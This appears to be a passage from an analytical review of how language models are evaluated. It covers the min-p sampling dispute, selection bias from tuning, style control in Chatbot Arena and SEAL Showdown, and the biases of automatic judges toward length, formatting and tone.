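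The participants also commented on which sampler they preferred. The paper reported that they frequently found min-p's stories more coherent and creative. But Schaeffer and colleagues labelled the comments by hand and found that more people preferred plain sampling than min-p, and that min-p was only slightly ahead of top-p.

### The second human study

Nguyen and colleagues responded with a new study that used complete stories, more experienced raters and instructions to penalize incoherence. They also replaced the top-p setting of 0.1. Each cell in the table below gives quality, then diversity.

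| Temperature | Plain | Top-p, 0.9 | Top-p, 0.95 | Min-p, 0.1 | Min-p, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4, 6.7 | 6.7, 6.2 | 7.2, 6.5 | 7.6, 7.0 | 7.3, 6.6 |
| 2 | 1.0, 1.1 | 7.4, 7.0 | 1.4, 1.4 | 7.5, 7.1 | 6.0, 7.8 |
| 3 | 1.0, 1.1 | 1.2, 1.3 | 1.0, 1.1 | 5.8, 5.9 | 1.3, 1.3 |

Min-p again holds up much better at high temperatures. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that it has large leads only at temperatures where its own quality is lower than at τ = 1, so a writer who wants good stories gains nothing by using them. A higher temperature could still be useful if it brought diversity that a lower one can't. The only clear evidence that it does is the diversity score of 7.8 at τ = 2, but according to Schaeffer and colleagues the posted data give 5.8. The newest version of the min-p paper still has 7.8. If 5.8 is right, the best diversity score is 7.1, compared with 7.0 for both top-p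 at the same temperature and min-p at τ = 1.

The first study showed much smaller differences at high temperatures. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to their software, which applied temperature after truncation had already removed the unlikely tokens. That can't be the whole explanation, because plain sampling involves no truncation, and its quality at τ = 3 still fell from about 6.8 to 1.0 between the two studies. The same software by default samples only from the 50 most probable tokens, so the first study's "plain" sampling may also have been truncated.

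### The best of many settings

By Schaeffer and colleagues' count, min-p had about twice as many settings as top-p and ten times as many as plain sampling in the judged comparison. Trying more settings raises the chance of finding a combination that really is better, but also the chance that one scores higher by luck. One can calculate the gain expected from luck alone.

Suppose *n* settings have the same true win rate μ, and each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with standard error σ. The best score is μ + σ*M*, where *M* is the largest of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. *M* is below *z* only if all *n* draws are, which has probability Φ(*z*)^*n*, where Φ is the normal distribution function. Differentiating gives the density of *M*, and averaging over it gives

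E[best score] − μ = σ ∫ *z* · *n* φ(*z*) Φ(*z*)^(*n*−1) d*z*,

where φ is the normal density and the integral runs over all *z*. For *n* = 10 the integral is 1.54. With AlpacaEval's standard error of 1.8 points (1.76 before rounding), the best of ten equally good settings therefore looks 2.7 points better than it is.

| Settings tried | Expected maximum, in standard errors | Expected excess, in points |
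|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 4.4 |

These figures are upper estimates for a real benchmark, because all the settings answer the same prompts. If many of the prompts happen to suit the model, every setting's score rises, and that shared error doesn't help one setting beat another. When the errors of any two settings have correlation ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). For ten settings, it would be 1.9 points at ρ = 0.5 and 1.4 at ρ = 0.75.

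The min-p paper contains a small test of this. Its best setting, a fraction of 0.1 at τ = 1.5, won 56.5% of comparisons. The same setting won 52.9% with another random seed. One pair of runs can't measure the selection effect, but we would expect the highest of many scores to drop when repeated. The 52.9% figure is the better estimate, and several neighboring min-p settings also scored about 53%. Min-p plausibly has a true advantage of around three points over plain sampling at τ = 1. Its advantage over the best top-p setting, which won 51.3%, would be less than two points, or about one standard error.

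The paper's full table has 17 runs with min-p and nine with top-p, but this difference matters less than which scores the main table reported. If all the runs were equally good and had independent errors, the best of 17 would beat the best of nine by only 0.6 points on average. The main table didn't compare the two samplers' best scores. At τ = 1, it reported 52.0% for min-p and left out a second setting at 50.1%, while for top-p it reported 50.1% and left out settings at 50.2% and 50.4%. Schaeffer and colleagues call this selective reporting. The top-p scores are too close together for the choice among them to matter, but the choice of min-p setting accounts for nearly all of the reported two-point lead.

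### Comparing methods at equal numbers of settings

Giving every method the same number of tries corrects for unequal tuning. For each sampler, one draws *N* of the tested settings at random and records the highest score, then repeats this many times and averages the highest scores. Plotting this average against *N* shows the best score to expect from each sampler after a given amount of tuning.

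Schaeffer and colleagues did this on GSM8K for *N* from 1 to 100, with 150 draws each time. They tested nine models from the Qwen, Mistral, Llama and Gemma families, each before and after post-training (18 in all), at 31 temperatures from 0 to 3. At each temperature, they tried six settings each for top-k (which keeps a fixed number of tokens), top-p and min-p, and they ran every combination with three random seeds. This took about 6,000 hours on A100 processors. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Schaeffer (2025) says that the sampler made little difference for 15 of the 18 models and that top-p did better for the other three.

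Nguyen's team objected that the sweep had used a prompt format meant only for Llama models, although the critics had copied it from the team's notebook. A second sweep with the standard format gave nearly the same results, except that min-p did better on two models, the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. So min-p had no consistent advantage in peak accuracy.

Peak accuracy is a demanding standard for min-p, however. At τ = 0 all four samplers become greedy decoding and give the same answers, and many of the models scored highest at low temperatures. With enough settings tried, the samplers' best scores are almost bound to converge. The sweep measures which sampler gets the most problems right, which is where the min-p paper had claimed superiority. The sweep doesn't test whether min-p produces better stories at high temperatures, and Schaeffer and colleagues say their conclusion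 of equal performance needs more research.

Trying the same number of settings for each method doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, either. Testing top-p at six badly chosen values would put it at a disadvantage, just as testing only one would. The winning scores are also still inflated by luck, even if by a similar amount for each method. Scoring the chosen settings on fresh prompts, as in the ExPO experiments, would remove this inflation.

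### Judging through a common baseline

The creative writing test compared min-p and top-p each with plain sampling at τ = 1, but not with each other. If preferences followed the Bradley–Terry model behind Arena's ratings, one could compare the two samplers by subtracting the log-odds of their win rates. Min-p's 56.5% and top-p's 50.1% would then imply that min-p beats top-p about 56% of the time.

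The subtraction fails if preferences are not transitive, that is, if A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A. Suppose a judge prefers whichever story is better on at least two of three qualities, and the samplers rank as follows.

| Quality | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plot | Min-p | Plain | Top-p |
| Imagery | Plain | Top-p | Min-p |
| Coherence | Top-p | Min-p | Plain |

Min-p beats plain sampling on plot and coherence, and plain sampling beats top-p on plot and imagery. A leaderboard with plain sampling as the baseline would therefore rank min-p first and top-p last. But top-p beats min-p on imagery and coherence, so the judge would choose top-p over min-p in a direct comparison.

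Schaeffer and colleagues cite evidence that language-model judges probably have non-transitive preferences, and conclude that the test allows "no reliable inference" about min-p against top-p. That conclusion is a little too strong. A perfect cycle is an extreme case, and if cycles are rare, the indirect comparison is still informative about large differences, though it isn't reliable for a gap of a few points. The same reservation applies to AlpacaEval, which also relies on a single baseline. Judging two versions of a model against each other would avoid the problem and need no more comparisons.

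### Changes to the paper and later disputes

After hearing from the critics, Nguyen and colleagues added the missing plain-sampling scores and the second human study to the published paper. They also withdrew a claim that 54,000 GitHub repositories with 1.1 million stars used min-p. The figures came from a text search that returned many false positives, but three of the four reviewers and the area chair had praised the method's adoption. The paper now cites the popularity of software libraries that offer min-p, which doesn't show how many people use it. They made these changes after peer review, and the paper still concludes that min-p is better in both quality and diversity.

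The critics are the main source for what happened next. According to Schaeffer (2026), *Why ML Conferences Have Lost Legitimacy*, conferences rejected the rebuttal several times, and ICML 2026 referred it for an ethics review over possible "insinuations of misconduct". *Artificial Hivemind*, which won a best paper award at NeurIPS 2025, used min-p to test whether a different sampler would make models' answers less alike. With min-p, 81% of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.7, and the paper concluded that the solution had to come from training. Schaeffer objects that nobody had shown that min-p increases diversity. The way min-p works supports this objection, because at a fixed temperature it only removes options, so any extra variety has to come from the higher temperature it makes usable.

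Schaeffer finds the same tuning problem in p-less sampling, a method without settings that received an oral presentation at ICLR 2026. For the main results, its developers compared it with other samplers, each at a single default value, and scored each method by its average accuracy over temperatures from 0.5 to 2. When they tried more values of top-p with Llama-2 7B on GSM8K, the best scored 0.264, compared with 0.267 for p-less sampling.

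## Style control in Chatbot Arena

Most of the evidence so far comes from automatic judges. Human votes could have the same measurement slack, and Chatbot Arena, with millions of blind votes from its visitors, is the natural place to look for it. In August 2024, people were asking why GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked so high there and Anthropic's Claude models so low. *Does style matter?*, from LMSYS, the research group that started Arena, answered that voters were partly rewarding length and formatting. Adding both to the regression behind the ratings changed the order of the models.

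### Style terms in the Bradley–Terry regression

Arena estimates the models' Bradley–Terry strengths, ξ, with a logistic regression that has one row per vote. In each row, the model on the left of the screen has the value 1, the model on the right has −1, and all the others have 0. Style control adds four terms to the difference between the two strengths:

P(left wins) = logistic[(ξ_left − ξ_right) + γ₁*z*₁ + γ₂*z*₂ + γ₃*z*₃ + γ₄*z*₄].

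The *z* values compare the two answers' length in tokens and their numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. Each one starts as a relative difference,

(left − right) / (left + right),

which LMSYS then normalizes to make the coefficients comparable. An answer of 520 tokens against one of 500 gives 0.02, while 40 tokens against 20 gives 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens in both cases. A model's style-controlled rating is its strength in this larger regression.

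AlpacaEval's length regression fits a separate length effect for each model, but Arena's style coefficients are the same for all models. The shared coefficients let Arena correct the rating of a model that never writes a short answer, because Arena can estimate the effect of length from votes on other models.

LMSYS fitted the regression with all four terms, with formatting alone and with length alone.

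| Terms included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length has by far the largest effect. If one unit is one standard deviation, as normalization usually implies, a model wins 56% of the time against an equally strong opponent when its answer is one standard deviation longer. That advantage equals 43 Elo points, while the same increase in lists adds about 5. On Arena's creative writing leaderboard in November 2026, 43 points separated first place from fifteenth.

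Suppose one model beats another 60% of the time, a lead of 70 points, and its answers are always one unit longer. Adding the length term to the regression shrinks the lead to 27 points, which means the model would win 54% of the time if the answers were equally long.

When the regression leaves out length, the coefficient for lists more than triples. Answers with more lists tend to be longer, so the list coefficient then includes part of the effect of length. The length coefficient could likewise include the effect of something else the regression leaves out, such as thoroughness.

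### The August 2024 rankings

The table shows some of the models that moved, with their overall rank under each version of the regression.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (experimental) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Grok-2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
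| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 16 | 14 | 8 | 11 |

Models whose ratings are too close to separate share a rank, so a small change in rating can move a model several places. Five models shared sixth place before the correction and ranged from fourth to eighteenth after it. ChatGPT-4o stayed first.

Three of the models that fell (Grok-2 mini, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash) are smaller, cheaper versions of larger models. A small model can probably learn the larger version's style more easily than its knowledge, as Zheng and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment suggests.

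Controlling for formatting alone raised Claude 3 Opus eight places, while controlling for length alone raised it only two, even though length has the largest coefficient. A coefficient gives the effect of one unit of difference in style, so a model's change in rank also depends on how much its style differs from its rivals'. Opus probably used much less formatting than they did.

On hard prompts, style control raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet from second to a tie for first and Claude 3 Opus from fourteenth to seventh, and lowered GPT-4o mini from fourth to eleventh. Llama 3.1 405B moved only from fourth to third on hard prompts and stayed sixth overall, though LMSYS describes it as rising substantially.

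### Emojis and tone

By 2025, the newer models on Arena had become noticeably more expressive. That April, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added the number of emojis and the tone of the answer to the regression. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash classified the chatbot's tone in each conversation into one of five categories.

| Feature | All terms | Emojis and tone only |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.238 | – |
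| Headers | 0.029 | – |
| Lists | 0.020 | – |
| Bold type | 0.014 | – |
| Emojis | −0.004 | −0.005 |
| Very negative tone | −0.003 | 0.001 |
| Negative tone | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Neutral tone | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Positive tone | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Very positive tone | 0.029 | 0.042 |

Length again has the largest effect, and tone matters about as much as formatting. Controlling for style lowered the ranks of Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and raised that of Claude 3.7, which has a more subdued style.

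The emoji coefficient is close to zero, whereas GPT-4 Turbo strongly favored emojis in Zhang, Xiong and colleagues' paired test. Voters may still respond to emojis, because emojis mostly come with a cheerful tone and the tone terms may absorb their effect.

Without any adjustment for length or model, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. These figures probably exaggerate the effect of tone. If newer models are both more cheerful and more capable, cheerful answers will win more often even if voters ignore tone. Very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time. Arena suggests that some of these answers respond to requests like "Roast me", where the user asked for harshness.

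The published examples of each tone show how hard it is to separate tone from content. In the "negative" example, a user says that Sally has three brothers, each with two sisters, and asks how many sisters she has. The chatbot complains about the wording and answers seven, when the right answer is one. In the "neutral" example, the user asks for a ten-word sentence in which each word is one letter longer than the last, and gets nine words that don't fit the pattern. A vote against either answer could easily be a vote against the mistake rather than the tone. The "very negative" example, however, correctly tells a user that nobody ever transported Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge.

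### Style control since 2025

Style control is still part of the leaderboard in 2026. Arena's published ranking history includes text, vision, search and document leaderboards, each with and without style control, but no separate version for sentiment. LMArena (2025) found the style coefficients fairly stable in recent votes.

In August 2025, Arena made Bradley–Terry ratings without style control the default for search, because style affected votes there differently than in chat. This implies that style control was already the default for at least some other leaderboards. In May 2026, Arena added a term for the advantage a model gets when earlier answers in the conversation came from the same developer's models.

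That term corrects for a circumstance unrelated to the model's general quality. A model shouldn't get a higher rating because a related model happened to answer the previous question. Length and formatting, however, are part of the answer, so correcting for them can remove something the user valued.

### SEAL Showdown

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) describes a similar leaderboard with different voters. People using Scale's chat application sometimes see a second model's answer beside their current model's, with both names hidden, and choose between the answers. Most of these users have a college degree, their median age is 31, and about 60% voted three times or fewer.

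An answer 2,000 tokens longer than the other answer won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Some of the remaining comparisons were ties. Scale's regression has terms for differences in length, number of Markdown elements (the markup behind headings, lists and bold type) and loading time. The table shows how each correction changes the ranks.

| Model | No control | Length | Markdown | Loading time | All three |
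|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| o3 | 9 | 10 | 5 | 11 | 9 |

The two Gemini models wrote the longest answers and lost the most from the length correction. OpenAI's o3, which often answered without Markdown, gained four places when Scale corrected for formatting alone. So a different group of voters also favored long and well-formatted answers.

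These voters also preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale suggests that people may take the delay as a sign of careful thought, but admits that a hidden common cause is possible. Extra reasoning is one candidate. In Scale's data, the thinking versions of the Claude models, which reason at length before answering, were slower and did better on difficult prompts. If extra reasoning causes both the delay and the better answers, correcting for loading time would take away credit for real quality.

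Few people enjoy waiting, so a regression that shows a preference for waiting is probably measuring the effect of something else. The coefficients for the other style terms, including length, could have the same problem, although it is plausible that people like length for its own sake.

### Meta's Llama 4 entry

In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick in Arena that differed from the one it released. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They published more than 2,000 of the customized version's head-to-head results and added the released version for comparison.

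The released model has ranked low since then. It tied for last among the 13 models on Scale's leaderboard in September 2025 and was 237th of 425 on Arena's creative writing leaderboard in November 2026. Newer models account for much of the low Arena rank, but the model was also below Gemma 3 12B, a much smaller open model from Google.

Meta had specially tuned the version it entered, so its score is not a training-free gain, but it does show that developers have an incentive to optimize for voters' tastes. The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires developers who want a score listed before release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they will release. Developers may still test several unreleased variants in private, so they can choose the one voters like best.

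### The missing experiment

Both of Arena's style analyses are observational, as both write-ups acknowledge. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better. Choosing which terms to include also involves some judgment. LMSYS writes that the "definition of a confounder is to some extent up to our interpretation".

A randomized experiment would change the style of one model's answers and collect new votes. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run such experiments, but Arena's changelog, which covers July 2025 to October 2026, doesn't record one. The closest is a study by Hu and colleagues, in which people compared GPT-4's answers with and without an added prompt that changed their content as well as their length.

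Almost any style prompt is likely to have this problem. *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (Cho, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) had three models answer 200 opening messages in each of 12 styles, such as concise, friendly or expert. A judge model then compared each styled answer with an ordinary one on all 12 traits. The judge rated answers prompted to be concise as more expert than ordinary ones 25.6% of the time, and more helpful 23.2% of the time. Prompting for efficiency also shortened answers, but the figures were higher, at 37.8% for expertise and 33.8% for helpfulness. Asking for an expert answer usually made it longer.

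Asking for both conciseness and expertise didn't remove the tradeoff between them. When Llama 3 8B was told to be concise, its answers beat its ordinary ones on conciseness 81% of the time but on expertise only 28%. Telling it to be both concise and expert raised its win rate on expertise to 71% but lowered the rate on conciseness to 48%, so its answers no longer seemed more concise than usual.

The judge was Qwen3-8B, a small model that may associate short answers with a lack of expertise. Human voters might not react the same way. But if the short answers did leave out useful detail, a trial that used such a prompt would measure the effect of the missing detail as well as that of length.

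Arena could measure the effect of formatting much more cleanly by removing the Markdown from a random half of one model's answers before voters see them. The words would stay the same, so any difference in win rate would come from the formatting. Length is harder to test, because someone would have to shorten each answer and check that nothing of value was lost. Even so, Arena would learn more about the value of length from a few hundred carefully edited answers than from another million ordinary votes.

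### Should style count?

The case for leaving style in the ratings is that style can make an answer more useful to its reader. A heading helps a reader find the relevant part, and a numbered list is easier to follow than a paragraph when installing software. Tone can matter as much as content to someone who asks for encouragement. LMSYS accepts this argument, writing that "it's not just what you say, but how you say it". The different style effects in search also support it, since a fixed bias towards long or tidy answers should be much the same across tasks. If the value of a style depends on the task, voters are probably responding partly to its usefulness.

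On this view, the uncorrected rating is the better guide for someone who will use a model as it comes, because it reflects how often people preferred the answers they actually saw.

The argument against counting style in the rating is that style is easy to change. A developer can ask for headings or a warmer tone in one line of a prompt, but can't add knowledge of tax law that way. The corrected rating, like AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, is therefore more useful to someone who will adjust the style anyway. The correction also gives developers less reason to train models to write long answers to win votes.

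Voters may also like a style that doesn't serve them well, such as an enthusiastic tone that could become tiresome after a week. In June 2026, Arena took a step towards measuring usefulness with a separate leaderboard for agents, models that carry out tasks with tools. It uses evidence of what people do with the results, such as downloading the files or asking the model to try again. Similar evidence for ordinary chat would help show which stylistic preferences reflect a benefit to the user.

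## What judges respond to when content and style are separated

Several teams have edited the style of answers before showing them to automatic judges, which Arena hasn't done with its voters. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) also asked judges to rate style and content separately. They rewrote Arena-Hard-Auto's judging prompt so that the judge compares two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style before giving an overall verdict. Most of the tested models were versions of Llama 3 8B with different post-training, and the rest included a few GPT models.

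Each model therefore gets one overall score and five separate ones. The table shows how closely each separate score followed the overall score across models, averaged over four judges (three from OpenAI, plus Claude 3.5 Sonnet).

| Criterion | Rank correlation | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Style | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.964 | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.906 | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.827 | 0.727 |
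| Conciseness | 0.097 | 0.114 |

Ranking the models by style gives the same order as ranking them by overall score. Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges put style ahead of factuality and safety.

The correlations are weaker evidence for this than they look. Correctness also ranks the models in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.906. And the same judge gives all six verdicts in one reply, so it may form a general impression and repeat it under each heading. The paper's factor analysis of 12,000 GPT-4o judgments suggests this too. Correctness, completeness and style all depend about equally on one common factor, and the published loadings imply a correlation of about 0.8 between the marks for correctness and style. When two marks are this closely correlated, their correlations with the overall score can't show which one the judge would follow if they conflicted.

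It is also unclear what the style mark measured. The prompt defines good style as varied, creative and friendly, with lower marks for long lists, generic introductions and pat summaries. In the published example, the top-scoring model's answer opens with "What a fantastic idea!", contains six lists and ends by wishing the user good luck. By the prompt's definition, that model should have scored badly on style, yet the perfect correlation implies that it came first. The style marks probably reflected the judges' overall preferences among the answers.

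### Planted flaws

A second experiment by Feuer and colleagues avoids this problem by changing the answers. They introduced one kind of flaw into all of the top-scoring model's answers and had GPT-4o mini judge them again.

| Change to every answer | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive vocabulary | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Shortened as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

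The factual errors were planted by hand, and GPT-4o mini made the other changes under instructions to leave the facts alone. An error in every answer lowered scores far less than an irritating tone did.

But the flaws weren't equally large. In the published example, the wrong version changes one sentence in a long answer to recommend inconsistent formatting for a chatbot's data, while the sarcastic version mocks the user on nearly every line. If this experiment used the same judging prompt, sarcasm also violated that prompt's explicit requirement of a friendly tone. The shortened answers lost explanations and tips as well as padding, so part of their 63% loss may be deserved. A fairer test would compare one wrong sentence with one sarcastic sentence. Even so, 13% is a small penalty for a mistake that could mislead the reader.

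Features that look impressive don't always raise scores. Adding genuine references to another model's answers cut that model's score by nearly half, and the judge often called the citations unnecessary.

Tone can still overturn verdicts in some of the newest judges. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed verdict instead of writing text. When the better answer was rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%, which is worse than guessing. Both answers in these pairs were meant to be correct, and the worse one was only less clear, so the models weren't choosing errors over facts. Typed decision models cost about a thirty-seventh as much as the language-model judges of 2026, which makes them attractive for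 large benchmarks, but the language-model judges were less biased overall.

Judges can also fail in a more basic way than by favoring style. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a program giving every prompt the same irrelevant answer reached an 86.5% length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval in 2024.

### Judged scores against SOS-Bench

To test whether judged scores track other measures of quality, Feuer and colleagues combined 19 existing benchmarks into SOS-Bench ("Substance Outweighs Style"). It has 152,380 questions with known answers and gives separate scores for world knowledge, instruction following and safety. About 85% of the questions test safety.

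Among models with only supervised fine-tuning, all three scores rose with the amount of training data, but the Arena-Hard score didn't. The team then applied DPO to three of these models.

| Fine-tuning data | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
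| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

The Arena-Hard score nearly tripled for the Tülu model and more than doubled for the Magpie model, while world knowledge fell in all three models. The changes in instruction following are within the margin of error, which is about 3.5 points for each score. These gains came from training, but they show that a judged score can rise steeply while the other measures hardly move.

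Feuer and colleagues go further and say that judge preferences "do not correlate" with concrete measures of safety, knowledge and instruction following. Their evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. The Magpie model gained the most on Arena-Hard and also the most in safety, where its five-point gain was well outside the margin of error.

They also compared rankings of eight leading models. Arena-Hard correlated at 0.51 with LiveBench and at 0.40 with HELM, two collections of tests with known answers. LiveBench and HELM correlated with each other at 0.94. With only eight models, a correlation of 0.51 has a 95% interval from about −0.3 to 0.9. Arena-Hard's relationship with LiveBench is probably weaker than HELM's, but it could be anything from absent to strong.

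None of SOS-Bench's three scores covers how clearly a model explains things, so it would miss a real gain of that kind.

### Agreement beyond chance

Developers usually defend automatic judges by pointing to their agreement with human votes. Norman and colleagues checked this in their audit of 21 judges, which produced about 541,000 judgments on three benchmarks. They corrected the agreement rates for chance with Cohen's kappa,

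κ = (*p_o* − *p_e*) / (1 − *p_e*).

Here *p_o* is the share of cases on which two raters agree, and *p_e* is the share on which they would agree if each assigned verdicts at random but gave each verdict as often as they actually did. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

Suppose people and a judge each label the same 100 pairs of answers.

| | Judge prefers A | Judge prefers B | Judge calls a tie |
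|---|---|---|---|
| People prefer A | 34 | 2 | 4 |
| People prefer B | 2 | 34 | 4 |
| People call a tie | 9 | 9 | 2 |

The judge and people agree on 34 + 34 + 2 of the 100 pairs, so the observed agreement, *p_o*, is 0.70. People choose A, B and tie 40%, 40% and 20% of the time, while the judge's rates are 45%, 45% and 10%. By chance they would agree on 0.40 × 0.45 + 0.40 × 0.45 + 0.20 × 0.10, or 0.38, of the pairs. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.38)/(1 − 0.38), or 0.52.

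On MT-Bench, the 21 judges matched the human verdict in 79% to 85% of cases, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Each judge's kappa was 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points lower than its raw agreement rate. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance agreement, which they put at about a third.

Correcting for chance can't explain a drop that large on its own, because if *p_e* is one third, 85% agreement still gives a kappa of 0.78. A more likely explanation is that the agreement rates leave out every pair that people called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. In the example above, leaving out the 20 ties raises agreement from 70% to 85% (68 out of 80). Kappa with the ties included is 0.52, so 15 points of the 33-point gap come from the ties and 18 from the correction for chance.

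*Judging the Judges* is a useful comparison because it counted ties as ordinary verdicts. On 400 MT-Bench comparisons, its best combination of judge and prompt agreed with people 71.0% of the time, with a kappa of 0.549, only 16 points lower.

So a large part of the drop probably reflects judges picking a winner where people saw none. This matters for training-free gains because people often see no difference between the two versions of an answer. For example, they rated URIAL and tuned models equal in about three quarters of comparisons. If a judge has to pick a winner in such pairs, a slight preference for one style can decide many of them.

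The audit also shows that a judge's performance on MT-Bench is a poor guide to whether it recognizes correct answers. On JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is objectively right, kappas ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench. GPT-4o mini, the judge in the experiment with planted errors, had a JudgeBench kappa of 0.33, compared with 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6. A stronger judge might well have penalized the wrong facts by more than 13%.

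### Length and formatting in newer judges

Norman and colleagues measured length bias as the correlation between the difference in two answers' lengths and the judge's verdict. The correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges on MT-Bench, and they conclude that length bias has become a minor concern under standard pairwise instructions.

These correlations are surprisingly small. With 2,391 comparisons, sampling error alone would typically produce values of around 0.02 in either direction. The judges were given the same pairs, so their errors would be similar, but it is still odd that none of the correlations came out higher. A correlation across existing answers can also hide a judge's bias toward length if the longer answers happen to be slightly worse, and the judge may then show no correlation.

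*Judging the Judges* tested the effect of length by expanding 50 answers to almost three times their length without making them better, so a fair judge should call each pair a tie. Another set of pairs had the same content in Markdown and in plain prose. All five judges were also in Norman and colleagues' audit, so the results can be compared directly. The first two columns of numbers give the share of verdicts for the Markdown or longer version minus the share for the other version, so 0 means no preference and 1 means the judge always chose the Markdown or longer version.

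| Judge | Preference for Markdown | Preference for the longer version | Length correlation in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 0.003 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 0.001 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 0.004 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 0.003 |

Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly preferred the longer versions, although the audit found almost no correlation for either. With 50 pairs, the standard error is about 0.13, so the slight preferences of Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o for shorter answers could be chance. The audit's finding holds for its own measure on MT-Bench, but it doesn't show that padding has no effect on these judges.

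Four of the five judges favored Markdown more than they favored length. On 30 of the pairs, two human raters showed only a weak preference for Markdown, choosing that version 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The sample is small, but the gap suggests that adding headings and bold type could still raise a judge's score by more than people would think justified.

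### Invariance and sensitivity

A judge can be free of all these biases and still be useless. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, therefore measure two properties together. Let *J*(*x*) be the judge's verdict on a text *x*, and let *T* be an edit to that text. Invariance *S* is the probability that the verdict holds when the edit changes only the form, and sensitivity *R* is the probability that it moves when the edit changes the substance:

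*S* = P[*J*(*Tx*) = *J*(*x*)] for edits to form,

*R* = P[*J*(*Tx*) ≠ *J*(*x*)] for edits to substance.

A judge that gives every text the same score has perfect invariance and no sensitivity. Most tests of judge bias measure only *S*, so this judge would pass them.

Chen and colleagues tested seven judges on whether a scientific sentence claims more than its evidence supports. Some edits to substance widened the claim, for example from one river basin to all basins. Others made it firmer, for example by deleting "may". Edits to form changed the formatting, the register or the order of clauses. Three people compared each original with its edited version without knowing which was which, and the team kept an edit only if the majority's judgment matched the intended effect. That left 246 edits to substance and 96 to form.

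On average, the judges changed their verdict on about 5% of the edits to form (*S* = 0.945) and 32% of the edits to substance (*R* = 0.319). They reacted to 38% of the edits that widened a claim, 26% of those that made a claim firmer, and 21% of those that deleted a hedge. *R* ranged from 0.093 for Llama 4 Scout to 0.561 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

The high value of *S* is partly a result of the design. The judges gave numerical grades, and the researchers chose the cutoffs that turned grades into verdicts so that *S* would be at least 0.90 for every judge. Looser cutoffs would have caught more edits to substance but also produced more false alarms. The main finding is therefore the value of *R* at that level of invariance.

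*S* also doesn't cover length. The team had planned two kinds of edit that were meant to lengthen a sentence without changing its meaning, but dropped both because the human raters couldn't agree on whether the meaning had stayed the same. Some of the padding included phrases like "as is well known", which make a claim of their own. Length-controlled scoring has the same problem on a larger scale, since even careful readers disagree about which words are padding and which are content.

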